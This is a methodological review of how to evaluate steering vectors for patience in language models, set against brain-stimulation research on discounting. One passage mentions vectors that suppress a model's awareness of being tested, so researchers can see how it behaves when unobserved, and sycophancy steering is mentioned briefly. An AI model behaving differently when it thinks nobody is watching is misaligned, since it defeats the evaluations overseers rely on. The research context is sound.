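It doesn't settle the question, because a strategic adviser would probably also tell people to wait for a larger sum. The vector could make the model imitate such an adviser without changing how much a delay lowers the value of money. The vector also came from answers with explicit time expressions, so it might make the model favour whichever option mentions the longer time.

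Researchers could separate time from abstraction by writing answers that combine them in all four ways:

| | Short-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Replace the broken pump this afternoon | Replace the pump in March 2036 |
| Abstract | Restore people's confidence this week | Become an institution people trust within ten years |

In the extreme case, the usual vector is the average activation for abstract long-term answers minus the average for concrete short-term ones. A crossed vector would be the average for concrete long-term answers minus the average for abstract short-term ones. It has the same difference in time but the opposite difference in abstraction. If the effects of time (H) and abstraction (A) simply add up, then:

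effect of the usual vector = H + A

effect of the crossed vector = H − A

Suppose the usual vector raises the log-odds of waiting by 2. If the crossed vector raises them by 1, time contributes 1.5 and abstraction 0.5. If the crossed vector lowers them by 1, time contributes 0.5 and abstraction 1.5, so "patience" is mostly the wrong name for the usual vector. The researcher should apply both vectors at their original lengths and at low strength, because effects are less likely to be additive at high strength. The same design works for vectors that contrast urgent with calm answers, or preventive with reactive ones.

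Participants discount a delayed reward less when experimenters tie it to a concrete event in their own future, which suggests that greater patience can go with less abstraction, at least in people.

### The competing-target test

A more general check is to compare a vector with one built in the same way for a rival target. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) introduced this competing-target test and applied it to two ethical theories. In Kantian deontology, whether an act is right depends on the rule behind it. In act utilitarianism, it depends on how much the act improves people's welfare.

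They used three open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. For each theory, they recorded a model's activations at layer 20 of 32 as it read moral dilemmas, first with a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons, then with an instruction that defined the theory and asked the model to apply it. They used three different methods to build a vector from the difference between the two sets of activations, and added it at the last token of the prompt and at every generated token.

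Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how well it applied each theory. If K and U are the Kantian and utilitarian scores, and the brackets show which vector produced the answer, the specificity is:

specificity = ½ × [K(Kantian vector) − K(utilitarian vector) + U(utilitarian vector) − U(Kantian vector)]

A vector can raise its own score more than any random vector does and still have a specificity of zero, if the rival vector raises that score just as much. Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity in advance at 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half a point on their six-point marking scheme. They classed a pair of vectors as below this margin only if the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval lay under it and a second statistical test gave the same result. This is stricter than failing to find a difference, which can easily happen in a small or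 noisy experiment.

They made their choices on four development situations and tested the vectors on eight new ones. All six combinations of recipe and positive strength fell below the margin in every model. They then repeated the main combination on further panels of 8 and 16 situations. The table pools all 32 and compares the vectors with prompts that define each theory:

| Model | Specificity of prompts | Specificity of vectors | Upper bound for vectors | Pairs with identical answers |
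|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.92 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

The result in the last column doesn't depend on a judge, because the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced the same answer word for word. In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer scored 0.83 for both theories. Naming Kantian ethics in the prompt moved the scores to 1 and 0, while both vectors left them at 0.83.

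The vectors for the different theories pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.90. Each is the sum of a part they all share and a part specific to its theory, and the specific part accounts for only 5 to 8 percent of the vector's squared length. The shared part was close to the direction for a general instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework, so the vector named "Kantian" mostly represented ethical theory in general.

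The low strength of the vectors is a serious objection, because two vectors that do almost nothing will look interchangeable. In the main experiment, the largest dose was between a sixth and a half of the vectors' original length, and most of the identical answers in Qwen were the unsteered answer. The results were less clear at one and two times the original length, where several pairs were too uncertain to classify and two in OLMo exceeded the margin. Even there, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, though the Kantian one lowered it further.

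Vectors can pass the test. Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which overlapped much less. At twice their original length, these vectors reached a specificity of 0.22 to 0.28 in all three models, still only 25 to 40 percent of what prompts for the two tones achieved.

The scores are less reliable than the comparison between vectors. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the first on the class of every prompt and vector it checked, but their Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34. The judges also disagreed in some cases about whether the vectors raised or lowered the utilitarian score. The well-supported finding is therefore that the two vectors changed each score by about the same amount, whether it rose or fell.

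Mráz and Shenk's vector has a different weakness. Subtracting short-term answers from long-term ones removes any general request to think about time, but leaves the difference in how abstract the two sets of answers are. A useful test would therefore compare the vector with others for related kinds of answers, such as abstract, cautious and preventive ones. A researcher could build these vectors in the same way, apply them at the same strength, and measure how much each one changes the indifference multiplier. If the abstraction vector makes advice about money almost as patient as the time vector does, the time vector is not specific to time.

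### Showing what a component does

The two sides in the DLPFC dispute agree that the region matters for patience but disagree about what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance (whether it matters) from its causal role (what it does). Disrupting or steering a component can establish its relevance. To find its role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation it supposedly performs, then using that to predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

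An experiment on mice shows how a second intervention can separate rival explanations. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in a region on each side of its frontal cortex predicts the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover in time. Evidently, each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

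The rival accounts of a patience vector also lead to different predictions. If the vector changes how much a delay lowers value, its effect should disappear when both payments arrive on the same day and grow as the time between them increases. If it produces a strategic style, it should also change choices that involve no delay, such as whether to buy a simple tool or a comprehensive one. If it makes the model favour long durations, the model should choose 90 dollars in a year over 100 dollars now.

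Where the researcher adds the vector also matters. Mráz and Shenk added theirs only after the model had read the delay, so it could change how the model used the delay but not how the model first represented it. Adding the vector only at the words that state the delay would test whether it can change that first representation.

Xu and Sun found that an intervention's effect can depend heavily on which token positions it changes. They replaced the activations at the last token of a neutral prompt, at every layer, with those from a prompt that asked for a particular theory. This exactly reproduced the second prompt's next-token prediction, but almost none of its effect on the full answer. The model evidently keeps drawing on the instruction's tokens as it generates the answer.

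### When a user can ignore the variable

Developers who only want patient answers can reasonably ignore whether steering changed the model's discount rate or its style, as long as they test the exact behaviour they need on new questions and use the vector for nothing else. An example is a savings app that needs advice favouring waiting, where steering produces that advice on the questions customers ask.

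The reply fails when someone uses the intervention for an untested purpose, because then only its name gives them a reason to expect it to work. Fast TMS made smokers more patient about money on a screen, but they smoked as much as before. A steered model might fail in the opposite way, by favoring long-term answers in situations where they do harm. In Mráz and Shenk's example, the long-term answer to a failing system is to redesign it, but an operator with a gas leak needs the short-term answer.

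Misidentifying the variable can also lead to a poor next decision. If stimulating the DLPFC does not help a patient, a doctor who thinks this region restrains impulses might stimulate it more strongly. Kapetaniou and Soutschek suggest that such patients may instead benefit from stimulating another region, such as the TPJ, depending on why they are impatient.

Finally, researchers sometimes steer a model to measure it. Xu and Sun mention vectors that suppress a model's awareness of being tested, so that researchers can see how it would behave in ordinary use. If such a vector also makes the model more compliant, the compliance could change its behaviour, and the researchers would draw the wrong conclusion about what the model does when it thinks nobody is testing it.

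## Repeating the result in new samples, prompts, tasks and models

Even with a sound measure, a checked dose and good controls, an experiment's result may depend on the few dozen people who took part or the one language model tested. Researchers can check this by repeating the experiment. A direct replication keeps the method and changes only the sample. A conceptual replication also changes the task, the type of stimulation or the model. It tests a broader claim, but if it fails, researchers can't tell whether the first result was wrong or the change in method mattered.

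### No direct replication of the first experiment

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2010 experiment by Figner and colleagues, although most of the case for the self-control theory rests on it. Some teams have run similar experiments. Ballard and colleagues also aimed slow pulses at the DLPFC on both sides, but in their main analysis they found no significant change for sums like those in the original experiment. *Ventrolateral prefrontal-amygdala repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation (rTMS) modulation of impulsivity* adapted Figner's choices for patients with borderline personality disorder, but stimulated a region lower on the side of the frontal lobe.

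In Cho's experiments, theta-burst stimulation of the right DLPFC made 7 and then 8 healthy people more patient. Members of the same group later ran a closer repetition, stimulating the same region at the same percentage of motor threshold in nine men with a gambling disorder. The men's discounting didn't change, according to the table in Moro and colleagues' review. Gamblers may respond differently from healthy people, and nine men are too few to show that the effect is absent.

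TMS results with other patients are no more encouraging. The same table lists no change in 40 people with alcohol use disorder, who had ten sessions over the right DLPFC, or in 20 people with depression, who had fast TMS over the left. Only Sheffer's smokers became more patient. With tDCS, discounting fell in people with bulimia or cocaine addiction but not in people with food cravings. The table's largest tDCS experiment, with 90 people, ran current between the front of the brain and the vertex and found no change with the current in either direction. Combining stimulation with cognitive training may not help either. *The use of combined cognitive training and non-invasive brain stimulation* found one study that measured discounting, in which training with real tDCS did no better than training with sham tDCS.

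### Pooling the studies

A meta-analysis can combine experiments that are too small to be conclusive alone. Lin and Feng (2024), in *Lateralization of self-control over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in decision-making*, gathered 33 studies of DLPFC stimulation. Compared with sham, stimulation meant to excite the left DLPFC lowered discounting by 0.51 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.81), which is the strongest single number supporting the brain claim. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with real stimulation would be more patient than about 70 percent of people with sham.

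The 33 studies also cover risky choices and reactions to unfair offers, so the result for discounting comes from only some of them. Its confidence interval is about as wide as four or five experiments with 20 people per group would produce if their results all agreed. If the results disagreed, it would take more experiments to get an interval that narrow. The estimate comes from a random-effects model, which allows for real differences between studies but doesn't correct for unpublished null results.

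In *The effects of rTMS on impulsivity in normal adults*, Yang, Völlm and Khalifa found a similar average effect on discounting for TMS alone, 0.59, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.86. The average combines seven effects from five studies, one by Figner's team, one by Sheffer's and three by Cho's. They found no sign of publication bias, but with only seven effects, their tests could have detected only severe bias. Their search ended in February 2017, so it missed Ballard's mixed result and a null result that Yang, Völlm and Khalifa published with another colleague the next year.

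Their average also seems to contain a mistake. They counted effects in the predicted direction as positive, and they predicted that stimulation that suppresses the cortex would make people less patient. They classed continuous theta-burst stimulation as suppressing. Cho's first two experiments, the only ones of the five to use it, made people more patient, so both should count as negative, but the reported average for theta-burst stimulation is +0.33. Reversing its sign would lower the overall average from 0.59 to roughly 0.47. The average for the right DLPFC is also +0.33, with the same interval, so it probably contains the same two experiments and omits Figner's null result on that side.

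Unpublished null results could matter more than any such slip. *Is the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex causally implicated in prosocial behaviour?* pooled 37 studies of the right DLPFC in which people made decisions about money that affected others. At face value, exciting the region made people less selfish and suppressing it made them more selfish. The researchers then combined statistical models that differed in whether they assumed a real effect and whether they assumed publication bias, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. They found strong evidence of publication bias. Once they allowed for it, the data were about four times as likely if stimulation had no effect as if it had one. Someone who began with even odds should now give the effect about a 20 percent chance. The corrected estimates were also compatible with zero for TMS and tDCS separately.

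This correction casts doubt on one of Lin and Feng's three main findings, that suppressing the right DLPFC made people more self-interested when they faced unfair offers. Their finding on discounting may hold up better because it concerns the other side of the brain and a different task. But the experiments behind it are of the same kind and similarly small, and nobody seems to have applied the same correction to them. A milder test for bias isn't an adequate substitute, since the earlier meta-analysis *tDCS effect on prosocial behavior* had reported minimal bias, partly based on a test that uses only the distribution of significant p-values.

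### How small samples mislead

Suppose Lin and Feng's estimate is right and the true effect is 0.51. An experiment's power is its chance of finding a significant result if the effect is real. With two groups of 18, about the size of Figner's, power is only 32 percent. For 80 percent power at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 15.7 / d²

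Here d is the true difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. For d = 0.51, the formula gives 60 people per group, and an exact calculation gives 62. If publication bias has doubled the apparent effect, the true d is about 0.25 and each group needs about 250 people. At 0.21, the lower end of Lin and Feng's interval, each group needs almost 360.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. With 18 people per group, the observed difference has to be at least 0.68 to be significant, so every significant result would overstate a true effect of 0.51. The significant results would average about 0.9. A second team that planned for an effect of 0.9 would recruit about 20 people per group and miss the real effect about two times in three.

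A significant result followed by a null one is weak evidence of a contradiction. Two identical experiments with groups of 18 would disagree in this way about 43 percent of the time even if the effect were real. Low power is much less likely to explain two significant results in opposite directions. If the true effect were 0.51, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result in the wrong direction less than once in a thousand attempts.

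Researchers need far fewer people if each person has both real and sham stimulation. If discounting in the two sessions correlates at 0.7 across people, about 20 people are enough to detect the same true effect with 80 percent power. But people can then compare the sessions and work out which one was real.

In *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel*, 33 people had both real and sham sessions, and they correctly guessed which was which 74 percent of the time. Almost a third saw flashes of light under the real current, compared with 14 percent under sham. The researchers accounted for these guesses when analysing accuracy in the memory and time-travel tasks, but not in the main analysis of discounting. They argued that placebo effects don't apply to a task that has no right answers. That is doubtful, because people who think a current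 is affecting their self-control may choose differently. The participants also had to remember to press a key every two minutes while they made their choices.

In that study, the researchers had predicted that the current would make people more patient. Discounting rose instead, and the rise was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers had not registered their predictions or analysis in advance. A single result like this, just under the significance threshold in one analysis and just over it in another, should hardly change anyone's mind.

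### Predictions fixed in advance

In preregistration, researchers publicly record their predictions and planned analysis before they see the data. In a registered report, a journal also agrees before the results are in to publish the study, even if the result is null. *Modulating preferences during intertemporal choices through exogenous midfrontal transcranial alternating current stimulation* (2023) is a registered report on choices between sooner and later payments. The researchers applied a slow (theta), fast (gamma) or sham current over the middle of the frontal lobe. They predicted that only the theta current would make people decide faster and more impulsively when the two offers were hard to choose between.

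The team wrote that the results "very partially" confirmed this prediction. People decided faster under both real currents. In an analysis that the team hadn't planned, this effect was stronger for hard choices under the theta current. In another unplanned analysis, people who scored higher on one kind of impulsiveness took more immediate offers when the choice was hard. The plan lets readers distinguish the failed prediction from the patterns that the researchers noticed afterwards. Without it, the researchers could have presented either pattern as what they had expected.

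A preregistered replication, *Can we have a second helping?* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2022), also tested the brain-imaging evidence for the self-control theory. It repeated an influential 2009 study in which people rated 50 foods for taste and health and then chose what to eat. That study suggested that the left DLPFC helps people weigh long-term goals such as health. The replication again found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the value of the food. This activity reflected both taste and health in people who controlled themselves, but only taste in the others. The replication found no strong support for the role of the left DLPFC, and the size of the effects depended on how the region was defined for analysis.

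This matches Lakhani and colleagues' meta-analysis of brain scans, in which signals of value were much more consistent across studies than differences between patient and impatient choices. However, results with food may not apply to money, and a scan that shows no difference between groups doesn't rule out a causal role.

Another replication concerns how strongly people respond to rewards, which is related to patience but distinct from it. People judge whether a cartoon face has a long or a short mouth, and correct answers for one kind of mouth earn money three times as often. People come to favour the answer that pays more often, and the size of this bias measures their response to reward. In 2013, Ahn and colleagues reported a larger bias after fast TMS over the left DLPFC than after sham, but only in the first block of 100 trials. In the second block, the bias was larger after sham. A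 second team found an effect only after accounting for how much pleasure people usually get from rewards.

Hadden, Penny and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-frontal stimulation does not reliably increase reward responsiveness*, then looked for both effects and found neither, and their evidence favoured no effect. The replication wasn't exact, because they used intermittent theta-burst stimulation instead of the fast TMS in the original study. The history is still a useful warning for studies of patience, because the positive result appeared first in one block of trials and then in a subgroup of people, while doctors had a published basis for using the stimulation on patients with depression.

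### Many prompts but one model

A steering researcher can ask a language model thousands of questions in an afternoon, which makes the margins of error look tiny. But these margins describe only how well the researcher knows that one model. Suppose the effect of steering on patience differs between models with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the effect on single questions varies within a model with a standard deviation of 50 points. If a researcher tests M models with Q questions each, the standard error of the average effect across models is:

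SE = √(15² / M + 50² / (M × Q))

With one model, this is 15.8 points for 100 questions and still 15.0 for 10,000, because extra questions shrink only the second term. Using five models with 100 questions each reduces it to 7.1. A researcher with only one model can't estimate the 15 points, just as ten thousand choices by one volunteer would reveal little about how much people differ. Models from one developer also share much of their training, so two of them provide less independent evidence than two unrelated models.

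The studies that have steered time preference cover different parts of this ground:

| Study | Models | Tests of time preference |
|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues, 2024 | Two Llama 2 chat models | Immediate or later reward |
| Braun | Llama 2 7B | Immediate or later reward |
| Raj | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B | Immediate or later reward |
| Mráz and Shenk | Qwen3-32B | Short-term or long-term answers, choices about money, travel plans |
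| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Short-term or long-term answers, written advice |

Raj's study is the best evidence that the effect isn't limited to one model. When Raj allowed accuracy on other tests to fall by up to 5 percentage points, every model had one steering strength that made it favour immediate rewards more and another that made it favour them less, at least on the questions used to choose the strength. But all four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the questions come from a single collection written by a language model. Mráz and Shenk used the widest range of tasks, including the only systematic test with varied sums and delays, but they tested a single model, so the claim that steering changes how language models trade money against time still rests on that model.

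### Choosing the best layer and strength

Researchers usually try a vector at several layers and strengths, and the best result of many is partly luck. Suppose a vector doesn't make a model more patient on average, but changes 10 answers in 100, each equally likely to move either way. The change in the share of patient answers then has a standard error of about 3.2 points. A researcher who tries seven layers and reports the best one should expect a gain of 4.3 points from luck alone. Trying 14 strengths at each layer gives 98 results, and if they were independent, the expected gain from reporting the best would be 7.9 points. A model gives similar answers at neighbouring strengths, so the results aren't independent and the expected gain lies between these two figures.

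Luck of this size could make a modest effect appear where there is none, but it could not produce the 59-point gap that Mráz and Shenk found at layer 44. The effect really does differ between layers, so a paper that reported only layer 44 would make it look about twice as large as its average at the other six, even if every measurement were exact. Mráz and Shenk avoided this by reporting all seven layers.

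A setting can look best by luck, so researchers usually confirm it on new questions, as Raj did. For immediate rewards, Raj had only 200 questions for choosing the layer and strength and 200 for the final test. After a first scan of all layers, Raj tried 72 settings, with eight non-zero strengths at each of nine layers. Even so, across all seven behaviours, the average effect barely shrank on the new questions. Cases with larger effects during selection also tended to have larger effects in the final test, with a rank correlation of 0.945.

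Luck mattered little there because the effects were large compared with the noise, and because Raj measured the probability of each answer, which varies less than a count of answers. The outcome could be very different with a weak vector and 100 yes-or-no answers.

Repeating a result on new questions from the same collection is a narrow test, because the questions share a format. When Raj had models write free text instead of choosing between two answers, the effects carried over unevenly. Those tests covered sycophancy, refusal and made-up facts, so we don't yet know whether the vector for immediate rewards would make a model's written advice more impatient.

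A second team also can't assume that the best layer to steer in one model will be the best in another. Raj compares layers by how far through the model they lie. Braun steered Llama 2 about 42 percent of the way through, Rios-Sialer and colleagues got their best results at 54 to 63 percent, and Mráz and Shenk got theirs for written choices at about 70 percent. The second team therefore has to repeat the search in each model. If it adjusts the search until the effect appears, it has replaced one kind of selection with another.

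### Prompts that move the wrong way

An average can also hide prompts on which steering has the opposite effect. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of waiting by 2 on 70 percent of prompts and lowers them by 1 on the other 30 percent. The average rises by 1.1, which a paper could reasonably report as a success, but nearly a third of users would get more impatient advice than without steering.

Such reversals are easier to interpret in a model than in a person. Someone who becomes less patient after stimulation that makes most people more patient may have had an unusual day. A model gives a prompt the same log-odds every time, apart from small rounding differences, so a reversal on that prompt is a real effect of the vector.

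According to Braun's summary, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that the reliability of steering depended heavily on the behaviour, that some behaviours could not be steered at all, and that vectors often worked poorly when the prompt differed from those that had produced them. Raj cites Da Silva and colleagues (2025) as further evidence that steering's effects vary substantially between prompts, concepts and models.

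Braun looked for signs that would identify an unreliable vector from its training data. If the differences that make up the vector all point in much the same direction, their average represents each of them well. Braun measured this with the cosine between each difference and the final vector:

agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, s)

Here dᵢ is the difference for one pair of answers and s is the steering vector. Suppose there are two pairs, with differences (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their average is (4, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.97 with it. If the differences are (4, 0) and (0, 4), the average is (2, 2), and the cosine is only 0.71. Across the 36 behaviours, vectors with higher agreement steered more reliably. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer were further apart along the vector and overlapped less.

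This gives researchers an easy check before they steer anything, although Braun tested it on only one 7-billion-parameter model. Reporting the agreement for a patience vector would help readers judge whether its effect is likely to hold on new prompts.

Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt for each behaviour. The seven vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well on average. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one tended to be hard to steer with the others. So there may be no single "impatience direction" for a second team to find, and a new vector that points elsewhere but has the same effect on choices would still be a successful replication. If a behaviour is hard to steer, rewriting the training prompts will probably not help much.

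Braun's explanation is that one straight direction can't follow a behaviour that the model represents along a curve. Time may be an example, since Rios-Sialer and colleagues found signs of such a curve in Qwen3-4B. The direction that separates an hour from a day could then differ from the one that separates a year from a decade. A vector might make a model more patient about long delays but have little effect on short ones, or even make the model less patient about them. Researchers should therefore report the share of prompts on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect, separately for short and long delays and for each wording.

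### From test answers to lasting decisions

Even a result that holds across samples and prompts may not change behavior outside the test. Sheffer's smokers became more patient but smoked as much as before. A recent trial had much stronger results in daily life. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating task-outcome value to mitigate real-world procrastination via noninvasive brain stimulation*, gave 46 chronic procrastinators seven sessions of either tDCS or sham stimulation over the left DLPFC, one every other day. Participants named a real task they had to do the next day and later reported whether they had done it.

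Before the treatment, 16 of the 23 people in each group put off their task. After the last session, 13 people in the sham group still did, but nobody in the group that received real current did. Chen and colleagues report that the benefit was still there six months later. Expectation is unlikely to explain the difference, because 21 people in the real-current group and 20 in the sham group believed they were receiving the treatment.

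A difference of 13 to 0 is also very unlikely to be chance, but it could have more than one cause. The participants chose their own tasks, so the treatment could have led them to pick easier ones, and they reported their own success. Chen and colleagues left two of the seven sessions out of the analysis because unexpected events had disrupted people's tasks. The participants given the real current were also younger, with an average age of 19.6 years, compared with 22.2 for those given the sham.

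The effect on procrastination was 1.52 standard deviations, three times the average effect on discounting in Lin and Feng's meta-analysis. Tingyong Feng co-wrote both the trial and the meta-analysis. Seven sessions may have a larger effect than one, but an effect this large in a group this small needs an independent replication, ideally with tasks that someone else can check.

The trial offers some support for the future-value theory of the DLPFC. People who received the real current came to value the outcome of their tasks more, and this change statistically accounted for the improvement, whereas the change in how unpleasant they found the tasks did not. But participants reported both these ratings and their own success. The main outcomes also didn't include discounting, so the trial can't show that greater patience about money carries over into daily life.

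Steering research has no comparable trial. Mráz and Shenk's travel plans come closest, since the model had to produce something useful instead of picking an answer. But it wrote each plan without reasoning first and never faced the consequences of an earlier decision. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a model that has no thinking mode. If a model reasons before it chooses, a vector applied at every token influences each step of the reasoning, so its effect might build up. The reasoning might also cancel the effect, for example if the model calculates the interest rate and bases its choice on it. Researchers will have to test each vector with reasoning switched on to find out.

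Persistence also means something different for a model. Steering stops when the researcher removes the vector, but the text the model wrote while steered stays in the conversation and becomes part of the input for its next choice. A researcher could remove the vector halfway through a long task and measure how quickly the model's choices return to normal.

An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps, also faces the same temptation repeatedly. In Mráz and Shenk's money test, the strongest positive steering at layer 40 raised the share of advice to wait from 54.7 to 80.4 percent. Suppose an agent waited at those rates while following a savings plan that needed ten independent decisions to wait. It would complete the plan about 0.2 percent of the time without steering and 11 percent of the time with it, so even the steered agent would usually spend the money early.

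## What evidence each kind of steering claim needs

A researcher who reports that a vector steers a model's patience may mean only that it changed some answers about money, but a reader may think the researcher has found the part of the model that makes it patient. These two claims need very different evidence, and at least three other claims fall between them in strength.

### Five claims and what would refute them

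Someone judging a steering paper can start by deciding which of these claims its title and abstract make:

| Claim | Evidence required | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The vector shifts answers on one task | On new questions, it moves answers further than random vectors of the same length do, and reversing it moves them the other way | Random vectors move answers just as far, or the shift disappears on new questions |
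| 2. It shifts a measured preference | Choices change in the pattern that a new discount rate predicts, in both option orders, in several wordings and under any treatment of missing answers | Extra choice noise or a fixed push towards one answer explains the change better |
| 3. It does so specifically | Vectors for rival traits change the preference much less, while arithmetic, other preferences and choices without a delay stay nearly the same | A rival vector has a similar effect, or choices without a delay change as much |
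| 4. It controls the preference reliably | With layer and strength chosen by a rule fixed in advance, the effect keeps its direction on nearly all prompts and in every task and model the claim covers | The effect reverses on many prompts or vanishes in a setting the claim covers |
| 5. Its direction is the model's own representation of the preference | In unsteered runs, the position of activations along the direction follows how much a delay lowers a reward's value, and changing only that position changes choices to match | The unsteered model discounts as before when researchers remove the direction |

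A paper that makes the third claim also needs the evidence for the first two. The fourth and fifth claims extend the third in different ways, and neither implies the other. A vector might control patience without being what makes an unsteered model patient, just as caffeine reliably keeps people awake but isn't needed for them to wake up. The reverse is also possible. In Qwen3-4B, time horizons were easiest to read at layer 26, but steering worked better several layers earlier.

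The fifth claim is about what the model does when nobody is steering it, so adding a vector can't establish it. A better test copies a single quantity between two ordinary runs:

h_new = h + [(h_other − h) · u] u

Here h is the activation when the delay is a month, h_other is the activation for the same offer with a delay of ten years, and u is the steering vector scaled to length one. The formula changes only how far the activation lies along u. If u is (1, 0), h is (4, 1) and h_other is (9, 6), the new activation is (9, 1). If the model uses this direction to weigh delays, it should now treat the one-month offer more like the ten-year one. If its choice doesn't change, either the delay affects the choice through other directions or later layers have compensated for the change.

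This claim needs more evidence than an accurate reading of the preference from the activations. Hu and colleagues cite research on human vision in which activity across much of the visual system revealed what kind of object a person was seeing, but only some of that activity predicted how the person categorised it.

### Where to set the thresholds

The table contains no numbers because there is no agreed standard for time preference. The following are proposals.

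For the first claim, researchers should compare the vector with at least 99 random ones, the smallest number that can give a p-value of 0.01. For the third claim, no rival vector should have more than half the effect of the real one. Then, if the rival's effect comes only from what the two vectors share, at least half of the real vector's effect comes from something else.

For the fourth claim, the effect should reverse on no more than 5 percent of prompts. A team can check this limit in an afternoon with 400 prompts, which give a margin of error of about 2 points around 5 percent. A limit of 0.5 percent would take thousands of prompts. A claim about one named model needs evidence only from that model, but a claim about language models in general should also rest on at least five unrelated models. If the effect were equally likely to go in either direction in each model, all five would match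 the prediction only 3 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for four.

For the fifth claim, removing the direction should eliminate at least half of the effect of delay on the unsteered model's choices. Otherwise, most of that effect must come from elsewhere.

Xu and Sun show how to tie a threshold to a purpose. They required two rival vectors to differ by at least 1/12 on their scale because that was the smallest gain they would count as useful. Their results also show why researchers must test specificity separately. In the development stage, three steering interventions passed every check of usefulness by raising the target score, beating random vectors and doing little damage to the answers, but their specificity was close to zero.

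A result counts against a claim only if the test could have detected the effect. Luo and colleagues recommend checking this by adding vectors that overlap with the real one by known amounts, to find the smallest overlap the test can detect. They did this for the average effect of their sycophancy vector, but not for the questions where it worked worst. The vector raised the average score but lowered the score by 1.5 or more on at least seven of the 128 questions, so it failed their worst-case test. Because they don't know how good a vector has to be to pass that test, they treat the claim as unestablished, not refuted.

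### What the published checklists cover

Three published sets of standards overlap with the table. Bergmann and Hartwigsen give twelve recommendations for brain stimulation, and Yuan and Vlachos published a five-item checklist for steering in August 2026. Hu and colleagues propose five principles for explaining how a network works, plus a preliminary one about measurement. They expect researchers to revisit the principles as evidence comes in and warn against using them as a fixed checklist.

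| Question | Bergmann and Hartwigsen | Yuan and Vlachos | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the measure suitable? | Choose the outcome that best reflects the expected change, and adjust the difficulty to each person | Plot how often the model gives each answer before and after steering | Ask how far the conclusion depends on the way of measuring |
| Is the dose right? | Simulate the electric field and adjust the intensity to each person | Nothing | Nothing |
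| What did the intervention reach? | Scan the brain or record an EEG | Compare the vector with the directions that favour particular answer words | Test whether later steps use the information, and treat the choice of component as a hypothesis |
| Is the effect specific? | Add a control region and a control task, and other times and frequencies where they matter | Steer on questions the model already answers correctly, and compare the vector with a direct push towards one answer | Predict which quantities should change and which should not |
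| Does the result hold elsewhere? | Nothing | Nothing | Look for what stays the same across conditions and models |

All three rely on the same reasoning about specificity. A change in the target outcome proves little until the researcher names something that should stay the same and shows that it did. Bergmann and Hartwigsen add that every claim of specificity needs its own control. For example, a control region can't show that the timing of a pulse mattered, and a control task can't show that the region mattered. They accept that one study can rarely include every control, so researchers have to limit their claims to what they controlled for.

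One of the twelve recommendations conflicts with the fourth claim. Bergmann and Hartwigsen advise researchers to reduce variability wherever possible, for example by testing everyone at the same time of day. This makes a small effect easier to detect but doesn't show whether it holds under other conditions. A steering team that fixes one prompt template for the same reason faces the same trade-off and has to vary the template later.

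The first item on Yuan and Vlachos's checklist applies only to questions that the unsteered model answers correctly at least 95 percent of the time. When the model often answers wrongly, steering can raise its score without improving its reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B got only 45 percent right on a set of logic questions, and steering raised this to 74 percent by pushing the model towards "entailment", which was always the correct label. The item needs some adapting for a study of patience, because a choice between 80 dollars now and 100 dollars in a month has no correct answer. Such a study would have to use offers in which waiting pays less.

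None of the three lists sets a minimum number of people, prompts or models, though Bergmann and Hartwigsen argue for larger samples elsewhere in their paper. The lists also don't limit how often an intervention may fail, and they don't require evidence that the outcome is a stable preference or a comparison with simply asking for the desired behaviour. Luo and colleagues' protocol helps with rare failures because it separates the average effect from the worst cases and reports results for each model.

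### Auditing a steering study and a brain study

Mráz and Shenk's study of Qwen3-32B provides the evidence the first claim needs. Their vector changed answers to new questions in both directions, far more than random vectors did. They used only one random vector per layer, well short of 99, but in the money test the real vector had a larger effect than the random one at all seven layers. If the layers were independent, this would happen by luck once in 128 times. They aren't fully independent, since each layer builds on the one before. The size of the gap is more convincing, because the real vector's smallest effect across the layers was well above the largest random one.

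The steering results provide part of the evidence the second claim needs. Choice noise can't explain them, because a model that answered at random would have an indifference multiplier of about 10 at every delay. Positive steering brought the average multiplier close to 1, and negative steering raised it above 10 at five of the seven layers.

A fixed push towards one answer is harder to exclude. Mráz and Shenk's prompt always named the immediate sum first, so a vector that favoured the second sum would have looked like patience. The effect was largest at long delays, as expected if the discount rate had changed, but a fixed push could produce the same pattern if the model was already sure of its answers at short delays. They also note that at some delays the share of immediate choices didn't fall steadily as the later sum grew. Repeating the money test with the sums reversed would show how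 much their order matters.

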